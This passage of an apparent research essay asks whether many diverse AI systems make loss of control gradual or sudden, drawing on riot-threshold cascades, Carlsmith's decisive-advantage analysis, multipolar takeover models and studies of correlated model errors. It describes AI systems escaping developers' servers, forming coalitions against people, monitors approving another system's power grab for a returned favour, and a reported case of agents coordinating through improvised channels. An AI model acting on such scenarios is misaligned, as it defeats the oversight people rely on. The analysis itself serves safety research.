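If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the average threshold barely changes, from 49.5 to 49.51. But after the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to join in, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the crowds are almost identical.

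No two people in the 100-person riot have the same threshold, so the crowd is as varied as possible. This variety lets the riot spread, because there is always somebody slightly more cautious than the last person to join. Variety alone therefore doesn't prevent a cascade. A gap in the distribution of thresholds stops the riot in the other crowd.

Granovetter also gives a formula for any distribution of thresholds. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people rioting in round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are at or below *x*, then *r*(*t*+1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The people rioting in the next round are those for whom the current crowd is large enough. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone willing to riot in a crowd of that size is already rioting.

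Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is small, almost nobody has a threshold near 0, so hardly anybody riots. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the mean threshold is still 25. Beyond that point, the number of rioters declines slowly toward 50.

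Below the jump, at a standard deviation of 12, the formula predicts that the riot ends with about four people. Above it, at 13, the number of rioters grows round by round from 3 to 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and finally 100. Only 12 people have joined after seven rounds, mostly one or two per round, but five rounds later everybody is rioting. A gradual start is therefore weak evidence that the rest will be gradual.

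Chance also plays a large part. Suppose a city's population has the same even distribution of thresholds as the 100-person riot, and crowds of 100 people form at random. Granovetter calculates that about half of these crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because they happen to lack someone with a threshold of 0 or 1. If each crowd had a 10% chance of turning into a large riot, a city with one gathering would probably stay calm, but a city with ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one large riot. AI incidents that fizzle out could be similarly misleading. An incident may have been harmless only because a particular model, tool or permission was missing, and each new combination could include it.

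It also matters who influences whom, because more connections can start a cascade or interrupt one. In the basic model, everybody responds equally to everybody else. Granovetter also considers people who give their friends twice as much weight as strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not normally join when 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the rioters, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations, these friendships usually reduced the full riot of 100 to a single rioter, because they broke the chain somewhere. They had much less effect on the crowd with the gap, where the total rarely rose above five or ten.

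There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI. Nobody has measured how much one system's escape would lower the thresholds of others, and a system can cross its control threshold without choosing to, whereas the people in Granovetter's model choose whether to join. The formula still requires only that the number of crossings so far affects which systems cross next.

### When diversity smooths and when it does the opposite

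*Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on networks whose parts can flip between two states, such as banks that are solvent or insolvent. Each part is more likely to be in a given state if its neighbors are. When the parts differ and have few connections, the network changes gradually as conditions get worse, because each part flips at a different level of stress. When the parts are similar and closely connected, the network resists change for a long time and then flips all at once. These findings seem at first to contradict the riot model.

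Variety prevents a sudden shift in the ecological case, but more variety causes one in the normal-distribution riot. This is partly because Granovetter holds the average threshold fixed and increases the variation, while Scheffer and colleagues study what happens as stress increases, which corresponds to thresholds falling for everybody. We can test the riot model in the same way by letting the average threshold fall slowly, as it might if the police became weaker each week.

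For a crowd of 100 with normally distributed thresholds, the riot formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation | Average threshold when the jump comes | Rioters just before the jump | Rioters after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 100 |
| 12.2 | 25 | 6 | nearly 100 |
| 20 | 36 | 12 | nearly 100 |
| 30 | 45 | 22 | 95 |
| 40 or more | no jump | – | – |

A crowd of people with similar thresholds holds out longest. Little happens until its average threshold falls to 12, and then everybody joins with almost no warning. In a more varied crowd, the jump comes sooner, while the average threshold is still fairly high, but more people are already rioting by then. The jump disappears only when the standard deviation of the thresholds reaches about 40, and the number of rioters then rises smoothly as the average threshold falls.

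Once the value reaches 40, each additional rioter always brings in fewer than one other, so a chain of followers dies out by itself. If at any stage each new rioter brings in more than one other, the number of rioters can jump. A moderate increase in variety can therefore make a cascade come sooner, even though a large enough increase would prevent it.

The same reasoning applies to connections, because each crossing also triggers fewer others when influence is weaker. Scheffer and colleagues add that connections can help a network recover from small damage. Organisms from nearby reefs can repair a damaged coral reef, and the wider financial system can rescue a failing bank. But these recoveries can hide a growing weakness. Caribbean reefs recovered repeatedly from storms and were considered very resilient, until a sea urchin disease led to a sudden collapse across the region in the 1980s.

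AI systems could give a similar false impression. If developers share tools and specialists, they may contain one incident after another, and each success will look like evidence that the whole arrangement is safe. The same sharing could let a larger failure overwhelm all of them at once. Recovery from small disturbances often slows as a tipping point approaches, which Scheffer and colleagues describe as a sign that can help tell a fragile network from a resilient one. The sign is imperfect because some collapses come without it and recovery can slow for other reasons. Still, it is a reason to record how long recovery from each AI incident takes, as well as whether people recovered.

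Diversity among AI systems is most likely to make a loss of control gradual when a catastrophe takes many failures and each failure causes, on average, fewer than one other. If one failure is enough, adding different systems mostly makes the first catastrophe happen sooner. If failures spread easily, moderately different systems may be worse than similar ones, because some will fail early and the rest will be close enough to failing that the early failures set them off.

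## Critical points that remain when no single system can take control

Premise 2 of the diversity argument is that one system past its control threshold cannot take control alone. Even if that is true, people may still face a first critical try, because several systems may be able to take control together.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith's 2024 essay on critical tries describes four kinds of decisive advantage. They differ in how many systems have to seek power, whether those systems have to work together, and how close together in time they have to act.

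| Kind of advantage | Definition | How people could avoid it | What it takes to end in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take control if it tried, without help from other AI systems. | Keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to every single system. | That one system tries. |
| Coordination | A group of systems would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to do so. | Depend less on AI systems to restrain one another, or keep them from coordinating. | All the systems in the group try, and they coordinate. |
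| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a group of systems all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating. | Become able to handle many failures at once. Blocking communication is not enough. | All the systems in the group seek power within that short period. |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period. | Notice and correct each failure before the next ones come. | All the systems in the group seek power at some time in the long period. |

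People could lose control even if AI systems don't coordinate. Suppose a system copies itself out of its developer's computers and spreads through server farms in one country. Later, a second system does the same in another country, perhaps without any information about the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain the escapes, people could lose power even if the systems are fighting each other. Similarly, Spanish conquistadors conquered Mexico and Peru even though they fought one another in both places.

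In Carlsmith's example, much depends on the time between the escapes. If the second comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then. If it comes a few days later, they have to deal with both at once.

Ten escapes in one week are harder to cope with than ten spread over two years, which is why Carlsmith considers the long-term kind of advantage easier to avoid than the short-term kind. But the long-term kind is more dangerous if it does arise, because the failures need only be loosely related.

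Failures can also cluster by chance. If two systems each escape at a random time in the same year, the chance that they escape within a week of each other is about 4%, and the chance that they escape within six months of each other is 75%. With ten such systems, the chance that at least two escape within a week of each other is about 85%.

These figures assume that the escapes are independent. Carlsmith gives two reasons why they might not be, even if the systems don't coordinate. A war or natural disaster could make an attempt more likely to succeed for many systems at once. One system's visible attempt could also change what the others stand to gain, for example because it weakens the defenders or the others want a share if it succeeds.

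### When only AI systems can hold back an AI system

Carlsmith's main worry about premise 2 is that people will probably need powerful AI systems to make it true. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might require another superintelligence. If people can't follow what an AI assistant is doing, they might need another AI system to supervise it. A country facing an army run by AI might want one of its own.

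Suppose a developer builds system A, and only systems B, C and D can keep it from having a decisive advantage. Suppose also that power simply adds up, and that people have 100 units of it, A has 120, and B, C and D have 60 each. If everyone resists A, it faces 280 units and loses. If B, C and D all stand aside, A faces only the people's 100 units and wins, even though none of the three helped it. If B joins A, C stands aside and D defends people, A and B win with 180 units against the 160 that people and D have together.

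Real power doesn't add up this neatly, but the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If A could defeat people who had no AI help, then A and its former opponents together could do so at least as easily. People were safe while A was too weak to take control, but now their safety depends on enough of the other systems continuing to oppose it. The critical point has therefore moved from the single system to the group, and premise 2 holds only if premise 4, that systems do not act together, also holds.

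In a later essay, Carlsmith calls the broader situation a "global vulnerability condition". People are in this condition when they stay in power only because AI systems choose not to take it, because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed, or some combination of both. He thinks developers are on course to bring it about if they build superintelligent agents. He also thinks people may well prevent any single system from gaining a decisive advantage, but this hope relies heavily on the work of other powerful AI systems. That reliance makes it harder to prevent AI systems as a group from gaining such an advantage.

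A group that could take control won't necessarily try. Carlsmith points out that a coordinated takeover requires several things that a takeover by one system doesn't. All the systems needed for the plan must be misaligned and able to coordinate. The deal must also be worth it for each of them, although sharing power with systems that have different values leaves less for each. And they must prefer this deal to one with people, who might offer them a share too. Without coordination, all the systems would have to seek power independently within the necessary period.

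The risk of failure also matters more in a group. A system that could easily take control alone can ignore what would happen if it failed, but one that needs allies has to consider that an ally might report the plan and that people might then shut the system down. These are good reasons to think a coordinated takeover is less likely than the group's combined power would suggest. But they depend on what the systems want and whether they trust one another, so people would no longer be relying on the systems being too weak to take control.

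### Ways to depend less on AI systems

Carlsmith thinks people might not have to rely on powerful AI agents to restrain other agents. AI tools that don't plan or pursue goals could do some of the defensive work. For example, a tool could look for security holes and suggest repairs, which engineers would test before using. This seems promising when people have time to check the results. It is less useful against an attack that unfolds in seconds, because people would be tempted to let the tool act by itself, which would turn it into the kind of agent they were trying not to depend on.

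Defense may also be easier than attack. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay on whether one AI or many will dominate the future, says that cybersecurity generally favors defenders, especially if AI security engineers help them. It also says that a fully developed superintelligence would probably be very good at cyberattacks. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein read the research differently. They think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defenders may gain it as investment grows.

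An attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 holes and each side finds one at random, the attacker gets in 99 times out of 100. If the defender finds and repairs 90 while the attacker finds ten, the attacker still gets in about two times out of three. The attack usually fails only when the defender has repaired nearly all of them. Powerful AI might make such thorough repairs practical. However, defense would have to be easier than attack in every important field, because a system that can't break into well-protected computers might still be able to design a biological virus.

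People can also do some of the work themselves. They start with almost all the power, including control of the factories, the armies and the electricity supply. This advantage is strong early on but shrinks if companies and governments let AI systems run more of these things. Carlsmith also mentions more exotic help, such as computer emulations of human brains.

The remaining reservation applies even if people do depend on AI systems. B, C and D might be able to oppose A but unable to reach an agreement with it, for example because people monitor all their communications. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defense against systems only somewhat more capable than people, but a difficult one against far more capable systems.

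Keeping AI systems from communicating may already be hard. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in which many OpenAI agents in separate training and evaluation runs coordinated for several weeks through improvised channels. All of these agents came from one developer, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems from rival companies. But systems might not need a channel, since they can coordinate by correctly anticipating one another's behavior, as Carlsmith notes. For example, a monitoring system could approve another system's bid for power because it expects the favor to be returned. Blocking channels also wouldn't stop systems from seeking power separately in the same month.

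Carlsmith concludes that people will probably come to depend on AI agents in this way if development continues unabated. That seems right for highly capable systems, but the reservations are more useful for earlier ones, whose work people can still check and whose messages they can still read.

### The case for a balance of power

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Their working draft is about the "polarity problem", the question of how likely a single AI, rather than several, is to shape the future. It covers only general AI systems that plan strategically and seek power.

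Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will be aligned. They think having many survivors is probably better, because people may survive as long as a "critical mass" of systems is aligned.

The outcome depends on how large this critical mass has to be. Suppose there are 20 systems and each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

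| Aligned systems people need, out of 20 | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Twenty systems are therefore safer than one if people need no more than four allies, and more dangerous if they need five or more. With thousands of systems, people would almost surely be safe if they needed 5% of the systems as allies, and almost surely not if they needed 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate the critical mass of allies people would need. The calculation assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If all 20 are aligned or misaligned together, people have the same 10% chance of being safe as with one system.

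Even without enough aligned systems, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But small states have votes, territory or goods that larger ones want, and it isn't clear what people could offer a group of superintelligences. Bargaining with them may also be difficult. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that conflict between people and AI is especially prone to two standard causes of war: poor information about the other side and an inability to make believable promises.

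The systems may also fight each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one system might be safer. Aligning each system with its owners would not remove this danger. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that several AI systems could fail catastrophically at bargaining even if all of them were aligned.

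### Whether the leader can strike in time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how one system might defeat the rest. In the simplest version, with two systems, the leader prepares an attack and the follower prepares a defense, each as soon as it can. The leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time it needs to prepare and carry out the attack, *L* is the time by which the follower lags the leader, and *D* is the time the follower needs for its defense.

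For example, if the attack takes about 6 days, the lag is about 60 days and the defense takes about 3 days, the leader is almost certain to win. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the follower is usually ready in time, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. When the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins no matter how quickly the follower can defend itself. Release dates suggest that the gap between the two leading developers is at least three weeks. If so, a leader that could prepare a disabling attack in less than three weeks would win in this model.

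In this model, developers could also prevent a single winner by repairing weaknesses before a rival system attacks, which shortens *D*, or by limiting the resources available to every system. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, *A* is 100, *D* is 50 and *L* is 51, so the leader only just wins. If scarcer resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, *A* rises to 150 but *L* + *D* rises only to 126, and the attack comes too late.

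More systems make a complete victory even harder, because the leader has to defeat every one. If it had an independent 80% chance against each of nine rivals, it would have about a 13% chance of defeating them all. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack, since an unknown leader might strike first.

This is good support for premise 2, but the model assumes that the systems do not bargain, so it leaves out the coalition that Carlsmith worries about. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that bargaining, where possible, would make it more likely that several systems survive. But the outcome would still count as "multipolar" if those systems agreed to divide the world among themselves and leave people with nothing. The draft does not apply the model to conflict between AI and humanity, which they think would look more like a conventional war.

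Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have doubts about some of their own proposals. More projects to build such systems would shorten the lags, but would also make it harder for people to agree not to build them, or to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If the systems' vulnerabilities were more varied, one attacker would find it harder to defeat them all, but there might also be no single alignment method that works on every system. They conclude that more projects may not make people safer overall.

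### A role-play test of diversity

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a more optimistic case for many competing systems in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They argue that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI system, so they propose using misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. Developers would build systems with different objectives, such as following moral rules, seeking the truth or exploring new ideas, and the systems would keep one another from dominating.

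The proof that full control is impossible draws on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. But people can still prove that many particular programs stop, so the result doesn't show that developers can't control a particular AI system well enough. Nor does it show that a group of uncontrollable systems is safer than one.

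To test their proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave language models different roles. Some were told to serve human welfare, some to put environmental or economic goals first, and some to pursue arbitrary objectives. The models then took turns commenting in ten debates on ethical questions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

The team compared two groups. In one, a human expert in AI ethics tried to provoke commercial models into changing their positions. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, did the same to other open models. The team then analyzed 1,029 comments for changes in meaning, emotional tone and complexity, and combined these into a measure of how stable each model's opinions were.

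The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments covered only a few topics. The open models changed their opinions often and produced more than 12 clusters of related ideas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this variety as a sign of resilience, because it makes the group less likely to settle on one harmful view. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a summary from the senior author's university, adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course.

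The groups in this comparison differed in who provoked them as well as in the type of model, so the open models may have changed their opinions more because they faced two AI provokers instead of one person. The results also support the opposite interpretation, that models are less safe if two deliberately subversive participants can easily sway them.

The experiment has little to do with premise 2, because it measured changes of opinion in text. No system in the reported results tried to gain power, and none had to stop another from doing so. The models had also been told to act misaligned. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider AI unlikely to develop its own intent to harm people, and see human misuse as the main risk.

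The proposal also has to explain why the competing systems would protect people. An early version of *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) describes the systems as having "orthogonal or partially overlapping goals". Systems with goals unrelated to human welfare might well stop a rival from dominating them, but they would have no reason to keep people in control afterwards.

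### Groups that can do more than their members

The arguments for balance mostly treat the systems as rivals of roughly similar strength. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any task people routinely do, may instead first arise as a "patchwork" of weaker agents. Together, these agents would have abilities none of them has alone.

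In their example, one agent divides up the work of writing a financial report and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. Companies have good reasons to build such groups, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and using the most powerful model for everything would be expensive.

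If Tomašev and colleagues are right, developers could test every agent separately, find each one safely below its control threshold, and still miss that the group had crossed a threshold of its own. This could happen without the agents conspiring or hiding anything, because they would already be exchanging messages in their ordinary work, through shared standards that companies introduced for that purpose. It is therefore less realistic to rely on agents having no way to coordinate.

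The change might also be sudden. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could build up slowly as agents gain new skills, but could also appear when somebody introduces better software for dividing up tasks. The group could then do far more even though no individual agent had changed. Even if individual systems cross their thresholds at different times, that would give no warning of such a jump.

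People might not recognize when a patchwork of AI systems has reached general ability. Developers can test a single system for this, but there may be no clear moment when a patchwork gets there. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and any stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. People may also be part of the patchwork, doing physical or highly specialized jobs while AI agents set the goals.

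This is still a hypothesis. Writing a financial report takes far less ability than disempowering humanity, and even a group with general ability might not have a decisive advantage. The hypothesis would also matter less if single models became so capable and cheap that companies had little use for specialists. But as long as companies combine agents, the group is the right thing to test, and premise 2 as stated covers only its individual members.

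### How one system could regain the advantage

A balance of power can also end if one system pulls far enough ahead. This would most likely happen if one developer's AI improved itself much faster than its rivals improved. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, such a system would have to double its capability in a period much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor.

Suppose the leader starts improving three months before the follower. If its capability doubles every six months, then when the follower starts, the leader will be about 1.4 times as capable as it was at the beginning. If capability doubles every month, it will be eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. Once the follower improves at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If each round of improvement brings smaller gains than the last, the follower catches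 up.

The essay concludes, with low confidence, that a runaway lead is unlikely. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader in a close race would complete only a few rounds before others caught up. Adding new chips and power supplies also takes months or years. Returns to further research seem to diminish, though the evidence is indirect. But these limits may not apply to every kind of improvement. An AI might take much less time to rewrite the software around its model or learn new skills without retraining.

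A lead of a fixed number of months can matter more if progress accelerates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to a strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each takes nine months to reach a crossover point, then makes very rapid gains in the last three. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model doesn't reproduce this result, because it includes only the times needed for attack and defense, not how capable each side is. They leave open which approach is more realistic.

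The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers a cyberattack on rival developers the most obvious way. The leader could delete their models, or slow the developers down by introducing small errors that go unnoticed. A biological attack on their staff might take weeks to months. Winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long in a close race.

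Carlsmith counters that earlier AI systems would already have strengthened computer security by the time the first superintelligence arrived. Those systems, including some at the same developer, might also be supervising it. Rival projects would also be advancing quickly. He finds it unclear how much a superintelligence could achieve against large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people.

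Rival AI systems could also join forces against people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* predicts that AI systems would unite against a leading system, as human players do in multiplayer strategy games. An early lead in these games tends to grow because more land brings more people and more soldiers. The other players anticipate this and band together against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not all of them. Such alliances would protect premise 2 even against a system with a growing lead, but AI systems that can form them against a leading AI can probably also form them against people. The essay suggests that rival AIs might end their stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their power.

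## Whether AI systems from different developers fail independently

The earlier calculations with 20 systems assumed that each one fails independently. That assumption rests on premise 3 of the diversity argument, that systems do not fail from common causes. Researchers have tested it by comparing the mistakes of AI models, and have usually found more shared mistakes than they would expect if the models failed independently. They disagree about how many more, partly because they disagree about how many mistakes independent models would share.

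### What a small common cause does

Suppose 20 systems each have a 1% chance of failing dangerously in some period, and a tenth of this risk comes from one cause that would make them all fail together. That cause then has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each system has about a 0.9% chance of failing from causes that affect only that system.

| Systems that fail | Chance if all are independent | Chance with the common cause |
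|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 17% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| At least 10 | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 0.1% |
| All 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0.1% |

A common cause makes small failures slightly rarer, because some of them happen together in a single event, but it makes large failures vastly more likely. The chance that all 20 systems fail is 1 in 1,000. The number of incidents over many periods would be nearly the same with or without a common cause, so a long record of isolated failures is poor evidence that there isn't one.

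If a catastrophe requires three of the 20 systems to fail, they are still almost six times safer than one system that could cause it alone. But if it requires ten to fail, they are only ten times safer, whereas the catastrophe would be practically impossible if the systems failed independently.

### The effective number of systems

Correlation measures how strongly two systems' failures coincide, from 0 if the systems are independent to 1 if they always fail on the same occasions. If *N* systems have the same failure rate and the average correlation between pairs is *ρ*, the effective number of independent systems is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

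The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *N* independent quantities has a variance *N* times smaller than that of a single one, and a correlation of *ρ* between them multiplies this variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 systems and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more systems hardly raises this number, which can never exceed 1/*ρ* and is only 3.3 for a thousand systems with the same correlation.

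*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to 15 small models that made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflate such correlations somewhat. Averaging each model's errors on each question gives a correlation of 0.83, which falls to about 0.65 with methods that are less sensitive to these extremes.

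The effective number describes averages and is a poor measure of extremes, such as every system failing at once. In the example with the common cause, the correlation between any two systems is about 0.1, which gives an effective number of about 7. Seven independent systems would all fail at once in one period out of 10¹⁴, but the 20 systems in the example do so in one out of 1,000.

Groups of systems with the same effective number can also have very different risks of failing together. Suppose the 20 systems belong to two families of ten, and each family has its own common cause of failure with a probability of about 0.2%. The average correlation is the same as before, but all 20 systems fail together only about four times in a million. Estimating the chance of a joint failure requires knowing how shared failures are distributed among the systems, and most studies report only averages over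 pairs.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 mostly open-weight models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

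Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture matched more often than others. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy match about 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, and about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On the other leaderboard, the same change raises the rate from about 40% to 45%.

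In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. For the purposes of premise 3, a customer who bought both for safety would have had practically one system.

Part of the rise in shared errors among more accurate models may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared mistake. More accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their recorded errors comes from such questions.

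A test's format can also create false patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. However, the pattern depended on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the agreement among hundreds of others.

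Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, since (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option.

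Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Much of the case for premise 2 relies on the hope that rival systems will supervise each other, and these findings weaken that hope.

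Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each choose a language model at random and interview the quarter of applicants that the model ranks highest. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With real models, about 20% got none, which is roughly the share expected if only five or six firms were choosing independently. If every firm ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same people and 75% would get no interview, so the 20% reflects both shared errors and desirable agreement on correct rankings.

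On some tasks, models mostly make different mistakes. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It found major errors in translations of 150 passages. For 132 of these passages, only one translation had a major error, and no passage had major errors in all four. But the study may have missed shared mistakes, because it judged only translations that a numerical measure had flagged as unusual. It left 322 of the 600 translations of these passages unjudged.

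### Errors in forecasting

The highest error correlations between leading developers' models come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with random variation.

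The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct. The average correlation was 0.78 without those questions and 0.77 with them, so learned outcomes do not seem to explain the result.

A more serious problem is that both models' errors depend on the question's outcome, so neither error can be positive when the answer is yes or negative when it is no. Suppose half of the answers are yes, and two people pick every probability at random between 0 and 1. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, even though their guesses are unrelated. Spiro's correlations are therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw, and the comparison with people is fair only if researchers calculated the human figures in the same way on similar questions. Stronger evidence is that all three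 models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Even if models share many mistakes on average, some pairs share fewer than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify these pairs from the models' writing. They collected repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing the two models' answers together. The saving is large if the texts share many patterns. To remove the part of the saving that comes only from using the same characters, they repeated the procedure with the characters scrambled.

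Tieman and Markou compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks, where each model answered every question five times. Whenever at least one model in a pair was wrong, they checked whether both had given the same wrong answer, and corrected for the overlap expected by chance. This corrected rate of joint error fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict joint error on their own, since the rate was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant.

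More diverse pairs of models tended to have lower joint error, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Diversity accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in joint error between pairs. Measuring it might help a developer choose a second model to check the first, though even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

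### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote determines the output. The method makes software much more reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

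The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test in the million would be expected, and eight failed together on two tests.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. All the common faults they had found by then involved programs from both universities, so a shared school doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson also thought the specification was clear.

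They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest, more worryingly for AI, that testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, more testing would improve each program but increase the share of its remaining faults that other programs also have.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, however, Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. They also wrote that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though by less than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

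In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. In the million further tests, 27 programs never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

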